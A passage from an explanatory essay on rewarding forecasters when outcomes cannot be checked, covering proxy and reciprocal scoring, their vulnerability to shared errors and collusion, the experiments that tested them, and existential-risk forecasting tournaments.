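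A forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it, because the other team's median probably won't reflect it. For example, she may have read an important article in a language that few people know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This helps only if whoever finds the article can persuade enough teammates to shift the median.

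*Proxy scoring* compares each forecast with a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. Himmelstein (2021) gives two versions. One is the squared distance between a person's forecast *r* and the crowd's forecast *c*. The other is the Brier score she would get for each possible outcome, weighted by the chance the crowd gives to it. For a yes-or-no event, the second version equals

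*c*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *c*)*r*² = (*r* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The last term doesn't depend on her report, so both versions reward her for reporting what she expects the crowd to say. That report is honest only if she expects the crowd's answer to match her own probability on average.

Scoring a forecast against a crowd's forecast can be better than scoring it against a single outcome, which is always 0 or 1. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 percent will score worse than one who says 50 percent in the three cases out of ten when the event doesn't happen. If both are scored against a crowd forecast of 68 percent, the one who says 70 always scores better. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested the method on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with scoring by outcome when there were few questions.

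Both methods can reward a shared error. If everyone's forecast is ten points too high, the distances between forecasts stay the same, and so do the payments. Framing can produce such an error because everyone usually sees the same wording. In the earlier inflation example, a respondent who believed there was a 20 percent chance of high inflation said 29 percent when the survey listed two categories. If the same layout pushed both teams to 29 percent, and one forecaster noticed and said 20, reciprocal scoring would fine her for the correction, whereas payment by outcome would reward her.

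People can also agree on an answer in advance. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a related scheme in which online workers earned more when their reports matched in certain ways. Over repeated rounds, the workers settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while a group paid a fixed fee reported more honestly. But the test made coordination unusually easy, and workers could find the truth without effort.

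### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. There were three groups, each with five prizes of $100, and everyone earned $5. In the first group, the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the outcomes. In the second, they went to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament. In the third, the winners were chosen at random, and participants knew that nobody would score their forecasts.

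| What decided the prizes | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

Errors are in standard deviations of the unscored group, so lower is better. Both scored groups clearly beat the unscored one. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the group paid by outcome had a small, statistically significant lead when the researchers also counted estimates of how high or low each quantity might go.

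Payment worked better here than in the experiments with known chances, perhaps because these questions rewarded research. Payment may not fully explain the result, since people in the third group also knew that nobody would judge their forecasts. Lehmann objects that participants had to predict what a panel of experts would say, not what a team like their own would say. They may have trusted the experts to be right, which would make the truth an obvious target, so the experiment is closer to a test of proxy scoring.

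A 2025 study by Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee shows how payment based on other people's answers might help when forecasts cannot be checked. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one and could do extra unpaid tasks to earn clues. Those who bet on the true answer did the most tasks, those who bet on what other participants would say did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. People who did more tasks also made better predictions.

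For rare events, the most relevant evidence comes from *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025) by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring made people's reports significantly more accurate than unpaid ones, and worked about as well as the Brier score. Atanasov and colleagues also found that lists of choices, similar to the format Healy recommends for probability matching, took people twice as long as other answer formats and led more of them to drop out. Researchers can measure gains in accuracy only on questions whose answers can be checked, so expecting the same gains in forecasts about human extinction or the year 2100 requires a further assumption.

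### Tournaments on long-range risks

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose tournaments that would reward forecasters both for accuracy on questions that resolve soon and for predicting one another's judgements on questions that are hard to score objectively, such as those about the distant future. The same method could reward people for asking revealing questions or giving insightful explanations.

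The Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on such risks from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether short-run accuracy was linked to particular long-run forecasts.

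The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But even after months of debate, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Since neither group has the better record so far, the resolved questions give little reason to trust one figure over the other.

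Reciprocal scoring cannot settle the disagreement either, because the organiser's choice of reference group would determine which answer earns more. A forecaster would do best to report 3 percent if her payment depended on the experts' median and 0.38 percent if it depended on the superforecasters'. Under a quadratic rule with a top payment of $100, she would lose only about seven cents by reporting one group's median when her payment depended on the other's.

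Peer-based scores may be more useful for finding out early who forecasts well. In 2023, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock used data from two past tournaments to test a combined score, which rated resolved questions by outcome and unresolved ones by peer-based proxy scores. It predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their record on resolved questions alone, and it helped most when few questions had resolved. But Lehmann notes that the proxy scores were highly informative in one tournament and barely informative in the other, and that nobody has explained why.

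Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. *Long range subjective probability* examines judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts could not be checked until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, and accuracy declined faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage. The study gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right by choosing things that change slowly and rarely.
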